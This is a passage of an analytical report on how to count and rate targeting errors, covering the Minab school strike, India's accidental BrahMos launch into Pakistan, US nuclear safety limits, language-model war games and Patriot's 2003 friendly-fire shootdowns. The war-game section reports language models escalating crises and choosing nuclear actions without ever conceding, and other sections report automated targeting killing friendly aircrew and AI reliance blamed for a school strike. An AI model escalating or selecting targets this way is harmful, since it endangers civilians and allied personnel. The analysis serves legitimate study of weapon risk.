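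Khan told PBS News Hour that about half of the 20 harmful strikes had no discernible Islamic State target nearby. A claim that covers all three groups would therefore have a rate of 19%, and one limited to civilians taken for fighters about 10%. The second figure is rough, since fighters may have left without a trace. It also includes strikes based on outdated intelligence. In one, an informant had seen a mortar, but it was gone by the time the bombs fell, killing seven people in two houses.

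The field study could not separate the first two groups because investigators visiting a strike site could establish that a target stood next door, but would have needed the military's files to learn how many deaths the planners expected.

The narrow claim is better for judging how well a weapon recognises targets, because deaths that a commander knowingly accepts are not the weapon's mistakes. But people who live near the targets face all three risks. On these figures, perfect recognition would have cut the share of strikes that killed civilians from 19% to about 10%. A rate that covers all three risks can also rise because commanders become willing to accept more harm, even if the weapon works as before.

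Mistaken targets are probably also the hardest group to detect. Planners who expect deaths know where to look for them, but a precise hit on the wrong house looks like a success. The coalition posted video of the attack on the Razzo houses online, describing it as the destruction of a car bomb factory, and added the family to its count only after the journalists pressed the case. If expected deaths and mistaken targets each accounted for 100 harmful strikes, and a force detected 1 in 10 of the first kind and 1 in 100 of the second, its records would contain ten strikes with expected deaths and one mistake. Misidentification would appear to have caused 9% of the harmful strikes, when it had caused half.

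### US reporting since 2023

The Pentagon tried to repair this process with Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). It requires military commands to set up cells that collect reports of civilian harm from any source and archive their assessments. Nobody directly involved in an attack may assess it. The test is still whether a US operation "more likely than not" caused casualties, but the Pentagon now explains it more generously. A report meets the test if there is reason to believe that civilians died in an American attack and no stronger reason to doubt it. If a report lacks a date or place, the cell should try to ask whoever sent it.

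The Department of War's (formerly Defense) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three attacks in Yemen. Because the areas were contested, the units involved relied on intelligence, imagery and published information, and did not visit the sites or interview witnesses. Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under assessment in February 2026. The department also added eight deaths from a January 2018 operation in Iraq, after an assessment that did include site visits and interviews. The report does not give the number of strikes, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

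Official documents therefore still describe the 2023 rules as the Pentagon's procedure. It is less certain what has happened to the staff who apply them. Erfan (2026) writes that Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that staffing cuts had contributed to the bombing of an Iranian school, and describes the Pentagon's civilian-protection office as "gutted". Erfan's newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is openly hostile to the Trump administration.

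On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Estimates of the dead range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). Within two weeks, an early Pentagon finding attributed it to a "targeting error", according to *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026).

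The full investigation does not appear to be public. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded its release in July. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the review, also lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on AI. If that is right, Minab was a case of mistaken targeting like the Razzo houses, though on a far larger scale.

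The strike killed so many people that it was unlikely to go unnoticed, so a rate that covers all civilian deaths can already include it. A rate limited to mistaken targets depends on an official account of the cause. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said the investigation had sat with a military command for months and that leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that would normally help explain such a strike.

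## India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan in 2022

On 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It landed 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* reports that the missile damaged a wall in a residential area and hurt no one. Targeting software was not at fault, but the launch raises the question of how to score an escalatory strike that does almost no damage. Even a complete count of civilian deaths would omit this error, although it could have started a war.

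### What the two governments said

Pakistan's air defence operators detected the missile over India at 6:43 pm. It turned towards Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. Pakistan's military announced the crash the next day. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, when its defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, as The Wire's *India Expresses Deep Regret Over Accidental Firing of Missile at Pakistan* (2022) reported. Four days later the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that India's missile system was "very reliable and safe", according to Siasat's *Accidental missile release 'regrettable'* (2022).

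The explanation changed in August. An air force inquiry found that three officers had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures, Janes (2022) reported, and the government dismissed them. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court, and in March 2024 the air force gave the judges more detail. The missiles' combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box, and the commander of a road convoy had not made sure that crews disconnected them before the convoy moved, according to Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan*. (The air force calls the vehicle a "mobile autonomous launcher", but it does not select targets.)

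Sharma disputes the findings. According to Kazmi, who writes for a Pakistani think tank, Sharma pleaded that he could not have prevented the launch and that two other officers had overridden on-screen safety warnings. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reported that he later called the air force's reply to the court misleading. Pakistan also rejected the inquiry, arguing that India was using individual error to cover up systemic lapses, and asked for a joint investigation.

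As with the Vincennes, the error count depends on whether a claim covers the machine alone or the machine and its crew. A mistake by three officers would not contradict Singh's claim about the missile system. If Sharma is right about the warnings, though, the design was probably also partly at fault, because it let a crew launch a missile by dismissing messages on a screen. A claim about the danger to Pakistan should count one wrong strike whichever account is correct.

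### Damage, or what the launch could have started

Under a rule based on harm to people, the launch scores zero. On the US military's MIL-STD-882E severity scale, it would rank as negligible if judged by injuries alone. The air force put the financial loss at 250 million rupees (25 crore), or about $3 million, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. That loss would raise the launch to "critical", the second most severe of the four grades. But most of the loss was presumably the missile itself, so the grade would have been the same if the missile had landed in an Indian field.

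The launch is also hard to count as an engagement, because nobody decided to use force against anything. The 2012 wording of the US directive would probably cover it, since the missile damaged a wall that no operator meant to hit. The 2023 wording requires force "against" persons or objects, and an accidental launch arguably does not meet that requirement. A claim about escalatory strikes therefore needs to include launches that nobody ordered.

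A rule that ranks events by their possible consequences puts the launch among the worst in this reference, perhaps above the shootdown of Flight 655. A lawyer for the Indian government told the Delhi High Court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war" (The Independent, *India’s government says missile misfire in Pakistan could have led to war*). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg News that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong (*Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike*, 2022).

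There is a good case for counting only damage. Investigators from both countries could inspect the wall and agree on what they saw. Counting possible consequences would set no clear limit, because one can imagine almost any stray shell near a border starting a war. A military could also exploit this vagueness by calling its own errors harmless and claiming that an enemy's nearly started a war.

But luck had a lot to do with how little damage the missile did. It could have hit a crowded building or a military base, and it could have arrived during a crisis. If only errors that cause damage count, a weapon would also have a perfect record on escalation until it started a war. The argument for counting near misses is stronger here, because a war between nuclear powers could do far more harm than the loss of a jet.

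It is hard to judge how near the miss was. Pakistani officials stood to gain from appearing both ready to strike and restrained. The Indian lawyer had a reason to stress the danger because he was defending the dismissals, while Singh had a reason to play it down. It is also uncertain whether the missile was armed. Pakistan's military called it "certainly unarmed", according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement*, but Kazmi points out that Sharma called it a "live weapon". Either way, Pakistani commanders watching it on radar could not have known what it carried.

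NTI's *A Perfect Record*, an essay on the US nuclear arsenal, describes the same problem for any event that has never happened: there is little data, nobody can think of every way a failure could occur, and assessments are subjective. One way to limit the subjectivity is to count one escalatory strike each time a weapon unintentionally crosses another country's border or strikes its forces, whatever the damage. The chance that the strike would have led to war would then be a separate estimate, which people could dispute without changing the count.

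### The chance of a wrong strike and the chance of retaliation

The risk has two factors:

chance of a retaliatory strike = chance of a wrong strike × chance that the other side retaliates

The first depends mainly on the weapon and the people who handle it, and the second mainly on the political situation. The March 2022 accident happened at a fairly safe time, because tensions between India and Pakistan had eased in the preceding months, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post (2022). The Stimson Center's article argues that a similar misfire during a crisis could be much graver.

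Invented figures show how much the second factor can matter. Suppose the chance of a wrong strike is 1 in 1,000 in any month, and Pakistan would retaliate against 1% of wrong strikes in a calm month and 30% in a crisis. The last row adds the assumption that crews handle three times as many loaded launchers in a crisis.

| Month | Wrong strike | Retaliation if it happens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
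| Calm | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | About 1 in 3,300 |
| Crisis, with more loaded launchers | 3 in 1,000 | 30% | About 1 in 1,100 |

The danger rises 30-fold from the first row to the second, although the missile and its crew are equally reliable in both. The third row is plausible because crises make mistakes more likely as well as more dangerous. During the early 2019 crisis, for example, Indian forces shot down one of their own helicopters, killing six air force personnel.

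An average over several years hides this concentration of risk. From 2019 to 2025 India and Pakistan had two major crises, from 14 February to 22 March 2019 and from 23 April to 10 May 2025. Together they lasted 55 days out of 2,557, or about 2% of the time. If a wrong strike is equally likely on every day, the average chance of retaliation is:

(0.978 × 1%) + (0.022 × 30%) = 1.6%

The crisis-days, which are only 2% of the total, contribute about 40% of the risk.

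The chance that a mistaken strike leads to retaliation is unknown. In 2022 there was one such strike and no retaliation, and the formula for zero events in a single trial puts the upper bound on that chance at 1 − 0.05 = 95%. This bound is very weak, and it applies only to calm periods.

Governments can reduce the chance of retaliation without changing the weapon. India did not use the hotline between the two armies' commanders to warn Pakistan, according to NDTV's summary of the Bloomberg report. A prompt call might have helped, though in a crisis Pakistan might not have believed it. A manufacturer cannot test whether a government would send such a warning or be believed, so its reliability claim should give the rate of wrong strikes and the conditions in which that rate holds. Governments would have to estimate the chance of retaliation themselves.

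### Missile-years, inspections and crisis-days

To compare exposure units, suppose a country has kept 200 missiles for ten years, which is 2,000 missile-years. In that time, its crews have held 40 inspections with missiles loaded on launchers, and the country has had 55 crisis-days. One missile has launched by accident, during an inspection in a calm month.

| Exposure unit | Amount | Rate of accidental launches |
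|---|---|---|
| Missile-years | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Inspections with missiles loaded | 40 | 1 in 40 |
| Crisis-days | 55 | 0 in 55 |

Missile-years are easy to count because a military knows how many missiles it owns, but they include disconnected missiles in depots, which are very unlikely to launch. If the country bought another 200 missiles and left them in storage, the rate of accidental launches per missile-year over the next decade would halve, even though its neighbours would be no safer.

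Inspections match the cause of the 2022 accident much better. The missile launched during an exercise that air force inspectors were auditing, according to BusinessWorld's *Commanding officer, others to blame for accidentally firing BrahMos missile into Pakistan*. The launch required a loaded launcher with its connectors attached, so doubling the number of such exercises should roughly double the number of accidents. But in a crisis, crews load missiles to use them and no inspection takes place, so a count of inspections would miss those cases. Counting every time a crew moves a loaded launcher would cover both exercises and crises.

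Crisis-days measure the time when an error would matter most, but their clean record is weak evidence. No accidental launch into Pakistan is publicly known from the 55 real crisis-days, which gives an upper bound of 5.3% per day. At that rate, an 18-day crisis like that of 2025 would have a 62% chance of at least one accidental launch. Days within a crisis are also no more independent than the Gettysburg's two shots. If each crisis counts as one trial, there have been two trials, and the upper bound is 78% per crisis.

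The number of crisis-days also depends on when a crisis begins. Counting the 2025 crisis from India's first missile strikes on 7 May shortens it from 18 days to 4. Anyone using this unit should choose the rule for dating a crisis before looking at the errors. The most informative claim would give the error rate per movement of a loaded launcher, separately for calm periods and crises.

### The US criteria for nuclear weapons

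The United States separates conditions in this way for its nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets these limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

| Conditions | Highest permitted probability | Exposure unit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | One in a billion | One weapon's lifetime |
| Abnormal | One in a million | One credible accident or exposure to abnormal conditions |

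Normal conditions are those that designers expect in storage, transport and wartime use, including a drop of up to two inches in a container. Abnormal conditions include plane crashes, lightning strikes, ship fires and bullet strikes. A nuclear detonation is one that releases more energy than four pounds of TNT. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it to detonate.

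Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that before US agencies adopted these units, they calculated the probability of a detonation in different ways. By the late 1960s, some assumed that an accident had occurred, while others included the probability of the accident itself. It was also unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and one year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, resolved these ambiguities with criteria essentially the same as today's.

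Having two limits keeps the quality of the design separate from the frequency of accidents. Take a weapon that only just meets both. If 1 such weapon in 1,000 has an accident in its lifetime, the total risk per weapon is about:

1 in a billion + (1/1,000 × 1 in a million) = 2 in a billion

If 1 in 10 bombs has an accident, the total risk is 101 in a billion. That is about fifty times as high, although the design is the same. A single blended limit would have made the bomb's designers responsible for plane crashes.

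As with aviation's target, testing cannot confirm such small probabilities. Confirming even the limit of one in a million would take about three million accidents without a nuclear detonation. Weaver lists at least 35 American accidents and incidents from 1950 to 1960. If all had been relevant trials, the upper bound on the probability of a nuclear detonation would still be about 8% per accident. But most were not relevant, because crews kept the nuclear material of the early bombs separate until shortly before use, so those bombs could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

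Engineers rely on the design instead. They put the critical parts behind barriers, add switches that respond only to a complex signal, and include components that fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. As in aviation, the calculation assumes that these safeguards fail independently. Weaver describes a 1961 accident in which they did not. A B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs, and only one switch prevented a detonation.

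A missile like the BrahMos could have similar paired limits, one per year in storage and one per movement of a loaded launcher. The nuclear limits stop applying once the enabling signals arrive, one of which a person has to enter, so they do not cover a deliberate decision to fire at the wrong target. An autonomous weapon selects its targets after activation, so it would also need a limit that starts then, and that limit would be its most important one.

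### Escalation scores in war games

Because real escalatory strikes are so rare, researchers have looked for evidence in war games that language models play. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model act as invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and the researchers scored them by severity:

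| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A country's daily score is the sum of the scores for its actions. All five models, now long out of date, escalated at first. In the scenario that began without a conflict, the average daily score was 20.9 for GPT-3.5 and 4.8 for Claude 2.0.

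The weights can produce odd rankings. In the same scenario, GPT-4 averaged a score of 9.8 without taking any violent action, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 but took nuclear action about 0.4 times per game. One nuclear action scores the same as 15 acts of posturing, so a model that postures constantly can score worse than one that occasionally takes nuclear action. The reported rate also depends on the exposure unit. GPT-3.5's nuclear actions come to 1.2 per game, 1 in 93 country-days, or 0.21% of all its actions.

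Small changes to the instructions also have a large effect. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, which had an average escalation score of 6.37. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score to 2.76, and making its output less random cut it to 3.33. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can reduce escalation, at least in this model, but a careless or aggressive prompt might increase it just as easily.

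Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games lasting 329 turns, the models led two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, which start at 450, featured in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

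Payne's game also included accidents like the BrahMos launch. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one, and only the side responsible learned that this was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. The models reached strategic nuclear war three times, but only one of these was a model's decision. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and an accident escalated it to strategic nuclear war.

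The situation strongly affected the models' choices. The median of GPT-5.2's highest step in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. This resembles the jump in the chance of retaliation between a calm month and a crisis, although Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

None of these figures is a rate of real events. Payne set the probability of an accident, so the number of accidents in the games does not measure how often real crews launch missiles by mistake. Every game also started in a crisis, whereas India and Pakistan spent about 2% of their days in a major one. The 95% figure would therefore overstate the real danger even if real leaders behaved exactly like the models. They evidently do not, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers in the past 80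 years. How far the models differ from people is still unclear, according to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compared six models with business students in four simulations.

The scores also have no natural unit. The researchers chose the weights, so an average of 20 does not mean that war is twice as likely as with an average of 10. The games also test how a model would act as a national leader, which has little to do with whether targeting software can tell an airliner from a bomber. The scores are more useful for comparing two versions of a model that advises commanders. If both versions play the same games with the same instructions, a large rise in the score is a reason to investigate before installing the update.

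## Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. Those two errors were 18% of Patriot's engagements, or less than one in a million of its observations of friendly aircraft. Patriot is closer to an autonomous weapon than the ships and aircraft in the earlier cases. People classified approaching aircraft on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, whereas Patriot's software classified them automatically and, in one mode, could fire without an operator's approval.

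### How Patriot chose its targets

A Patriot fire unit has a radar, a control station and launchers. A computer sorts the radar's tracks into classes, including ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on a radar's signal). The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

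Whether Patriot then fired depended on its operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, it would not fire until an operator authorised the shot. In automatic mode, it fired unless an operator stopped it, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led a study of the shootdowns for the Army. Automatic mode therefore made Patriot a supervised autonomous weapon. Its designers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where the sky was much more crowded and the software had more chances to mistake one object for another.

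The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that crews in Iraq followed a "largely automatic" procedure and had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. It could shoot at ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, at anti-radiation missiles. No Iraqi aircraft flew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. They did so because the system had mistaken both jets for missiles. It never had to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one, which is arguably the harder task.

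### A Tornado taken for an anti-radiation missile

Early on 23 March, local time, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's screen showed such a missile heading straight at the Patriot crew. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply, so the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

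Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types found worldwide. British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. They also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, probably a failed power supply. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the attack. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

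The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The British report calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the software was choosing targets without people.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at under ten seconds. The crew followed the rules in either case, and US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

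### An F/A-18 taken for a ballistic missile

On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns in his last email home.

There are two accounts of how this happened. In Central Command's version, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the flight path as a missile's. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports reinforced each other, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

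In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference affecting the radar caused the software to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before the system fired. An officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the reported missile, the interceptor's radar seeker detected the F/A-18.

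Both accounts describe one unintended engagement by a Patriot, but they disagree about who decided to fire. Central Command says people ordered the launch after the system misled them, while Hawley says an officer triggered it unintentionally. A claim limited to shots the weapon took by itself would include the F/A-18 only on Hawley's account, and would probably exclude the Tornado, since the crew that shot it down chose to launch. A claim about Patriot and its crews together should include both shootdowns.

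### The same two errors in four units

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly jets. The other denominators come from the Defense Science Board, which gives 41,000 sorties and 60 fire units over 30 days. Multiplying units by days gives 1,800 fire-unit-days. Multiplying sorties by units gives 2.46 million possible observations, each meaning one fire unit watching one flight. This is an upper limit because no fire unit saw every flight, though the Board also puts the possible observations in the millions.

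| Exposure unit | Amount | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US units | 11 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| Fire-unit-days | 1,800 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 250 |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 169,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| Possible observations | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 |

A 95% interval leaves out a 2.5% chance at each end, so it is slightly wider than the range for the Gettysburg's missiles, which left out 5% at each end. In each of the last three rows, the highest rate in the interval is about 30 times the lowest, because there were only two errors.

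The rate of 18% per engagement estimates how likely it is that a commander's next target is friendly. This likelihood depends heavily on how the software classifies the target. Of ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles, one hit a friendly jet (10%, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%). The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew. One case proves very little, but a commander who saw that symbol again would have had good reason to wait.

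The figure also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have given a rate of 2 in 92, or about 2%, with no change in the danger to pilots. Patriot also held its fire against six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Including those decisions gives 2 in 17, or 12%. But none of the 15 enemy missiles was a relevant trial for fratricide.

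Risk per sortie tells a pilot the danger on the next flight. The average risk of a Patriot shootdown was 1 in 20,500 per sortie, or about 1 in 680 over 30 sorties. The risk varied widely around this average, which includes tankers and cargo aircraft that may never have flown near a battery. The total number of sorties is also uncertain. *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (Dudney, 2003) gives 41,404 from 19 March to 18 April, excluding special operations aircraft and Army helicopters, among others. The U.S. Air Force reported 47,600 by mid-April. Using the larger total changes the rate to 1 in 23,800, a small difference compared with the width of the interval.

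**Observations.** An engineer wants to know how often the classifier is wrong when it observes a friendly aircraft. The figure of 1 in 1.23 million is the closest of the four to this rate, but it is a poor measure of it. If each flight came within view of six batteries on average, there were 246,000 observations and the rate was 1 in 123,000. The number of errors is also doubtful. According to Central Command, two batteries misclassified the F/A-18 and a third misclassified the Tornado, which makes at least three errors. If Hawley's account is right, the F/A-18 does not belong in the count, because the software tracked a missile that did not exist rather than misclassifying an aircraft. A rate for false tracks would need hours of radar operation as its denominator.

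The record also includes only mistakes that ended in a shot. The software may have misclassified many other aircraft that crews left alone or that changed course in time. Operational tests had shown misclassifications before the war. An engineer would need the logs of every track to find any wartime cases that did not lead to a shot.

The observations were also not independent. If sixty batteries had tracked one Tornado with a dead transponder, all of them would have lacked the same reply. The most relevant exposure for that error is the number of flights that descended towards a battery without working IFF. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 100 of the 41,000 flights had faulty IFF. The loss of the Tornado alone would then make the rate 1 in 410 flights, and excluding those that never approached a battery would make it higher.

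A planner deciding how many batteries to send, and for how long, could use the rate of 1 error per 900 fire-unit-days if the next war has similar air traffic. At that rate, 60 batteries would make about two more errors in another 30 days.

### The weapon's exposure and the pilot's

Fire-unit-days measure how long the weapons were in place, while sorties measure how often possible victims flew. The number of fire units connects the rate per observation with the rate per sortie:

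1/1,230,000 × 60 = 1/20,500

If every extra battery and every extra flight adds observations in proportion, the two kinds of rate respond differently when a campaign grows:

| Campaign | Expected errors | Per fire-unit-day | Per sortie |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | 2 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Twice as many batteries | 4 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 10,250 |
| Twice as many flights | 4 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 20,500 |

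If an army doubled its batteries, it could truthfully report that each one was as safe as before, even though the risk to pilots on each flight had doubled. If the number of flights doubled instead, the risk per flight would stay the same, but each battery would make mistakes twice as often. A claim that gives only the rate per battery therefore needs to state how dense the air traffic was, and one that gives only the rate per flight needs to state how densely the batteries were deployed.

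The risk fell during the 30 days because, after the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Patriot launched nothing more in that war. The later days are therefore almost no evidence of how often a Patriot that is free to fire shoots down friendly aircraft. Counting only the 15 days from 19 March to 2 April gives 900 fire-unit-days and a rate of 1 in 450. If flights were spread evenly over the campaign, a pilot's risk during those days was about 1 in 10,000 per sortie.

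The rate per engagement stays at 18% because all 11 engagements came before the change. But the rules had already changed once during those 15 days, when commanders put the launchers on standby, so the two errors happened under different conditions and the record combines two ways of using the weapon.

### Whether allied batteries belong in the total

The Board's figure of 60 fire units is rounded from up to 40 American units and 22 from four allies. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists 41 American and 13 coalition batteries, or 54 in total. Using 54 batteries for 30 days would change the rate only slightly, from 1 in 900 to 1 in 810.

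Excluding allied units changes the rate more. American crews made both errors, so 40 US units over 30 days give 2 errors in 1,200 unit-days, or 1 in 600. Hawley's 11 engagements also cover only US units, so the 18% is not directly comparable with a rate that includes allied batteries.

A claim about American crews should exclude the allied batteries, whose operators may have had different training and rules. A claim about the danger to pilots should include every battery that could shoot at them, because a pilot is in the same danger whoever owns the launcher. Allies can also fire on friendly aircraft, as the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026 showed.

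For a claim about the software, the allied batteries belong in the total if they ran the same version and friendly aircraft flew within range. Quite a few may not have met the second condition. The Army says the batteries served in eight countries, and one that guarded a city far from the main flight routes would have added 30 days to the denominator with hardly any chance of firing on a friendly aircraft.

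The allies' clean record does not show that their batteries were safer. At the American rate of 1 in 600, their 660 fire-unit-days would have produced 1.1 errors on average, and the chance of none at all would have been:

e^(−1.1) = 33%

### Why the Board lists three incidents

The Defense Science Board writes that Patriot "was involved in" three fratricide incidents. In one of them, on 24 March, a US Air Force F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery south of Najaf for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile at it, disabling the battery but hurting no one. The Army counts two incidents of fratricide in its statement and describes this one separately.

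Both counts are reasonable, because the Board was listing every fratricide involving Patriot, including as the victim. But the third incident should not be included in Patriot's error rate. Patriot did not fire, so the incident cannot be counted among the 11 engagements. It belongs in a rate for F-16s, with their attacks on radars as the denominator. Including it in the rate per sortie would give 3 in 41,000, or about 1 in 13,700, which is not a meaningful error rate for either weapon.

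The Los Angeles Times reported that the Patriot battery had locked its radar on the F-16 in preparation for firing. If so, the incident contains one completed error, by the pilot, and one by Patriot that the pilot's attack may have interrupted. Patriot's part resembles the case of the third Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg's crew targeted but did not fire on, and it fits best in a separate list of interrupted errors. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing, and a friendly radar that is about to guide a missile is as dangerous to a pilot as an enemy one.

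The wording of such counts is changing again. On 6 December 2026 the Pentagon said it would stop using "friendly fire" and call these events "Incorrect Targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Its spokesman defined the new term as "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". This would cover all three incidents from 2003, whichever side fired. The label suggests that targeting a friendly aircraft is enough, but the definition requires an engagement. Anyone counting from official records will have to search for both terms and check which events each one includes.

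### Small error rates in a large air campaign

An error rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but the Board pointed out that even "very-low-probability failures" could lead to fratricide when there were millions of observations. With an error rate of *p* over *N* observations, the expected number of shootdowns is *Np*, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table uses the ceiling of 2.46 million observations and treats them as independent:

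| Error rate per observation | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 50 million | 0.05 | 5% |

Patriot would have needed an error rate about 40 times lower than its record, or about 1 in 50 million observations, to have a 95% chance of completing a campaign of this size without shooting down a friendly aircraft. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 150 million observations without an error, or about 60 campaigns as large as the one in 2003.

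The imbalance between friendly and enemy traffic makes the commander's problem just as difficult. The Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, and 41,000 sorties to nine missiles is slightly higher. With only nine missiles to engage, cutting the friendly share of engagements from 18% to 1% would require the expected number of mistakes to fall from 2 to 0.09. That is one mistake in about 450,000 sorties, a rate 22 times lower than the actual one.

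Measures other than improving the classifier can also reduce the total. The Board recommended fixing the encrypted IFF mode, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. A corridor that keeps flights away from batteries reduces *N*, which would save pilots even if the software's error rate per observation stayed the same. The Board also wanted operators to have more control over each engagement. That helps only if they have the time and skill to notice an error, and Hawley doubts that people can watch a nearly automatic system for hours and then intervene reliably within seconds.

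### Fratricide as a share of casualties

Fratricide was usually measured as a share of a force's own casualties before anyone calculated rates per engagement or per sortie. This share caused alarm after the 1991 Gulf War. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reports that friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths in the war, while military writers had usually assumed about 2%.

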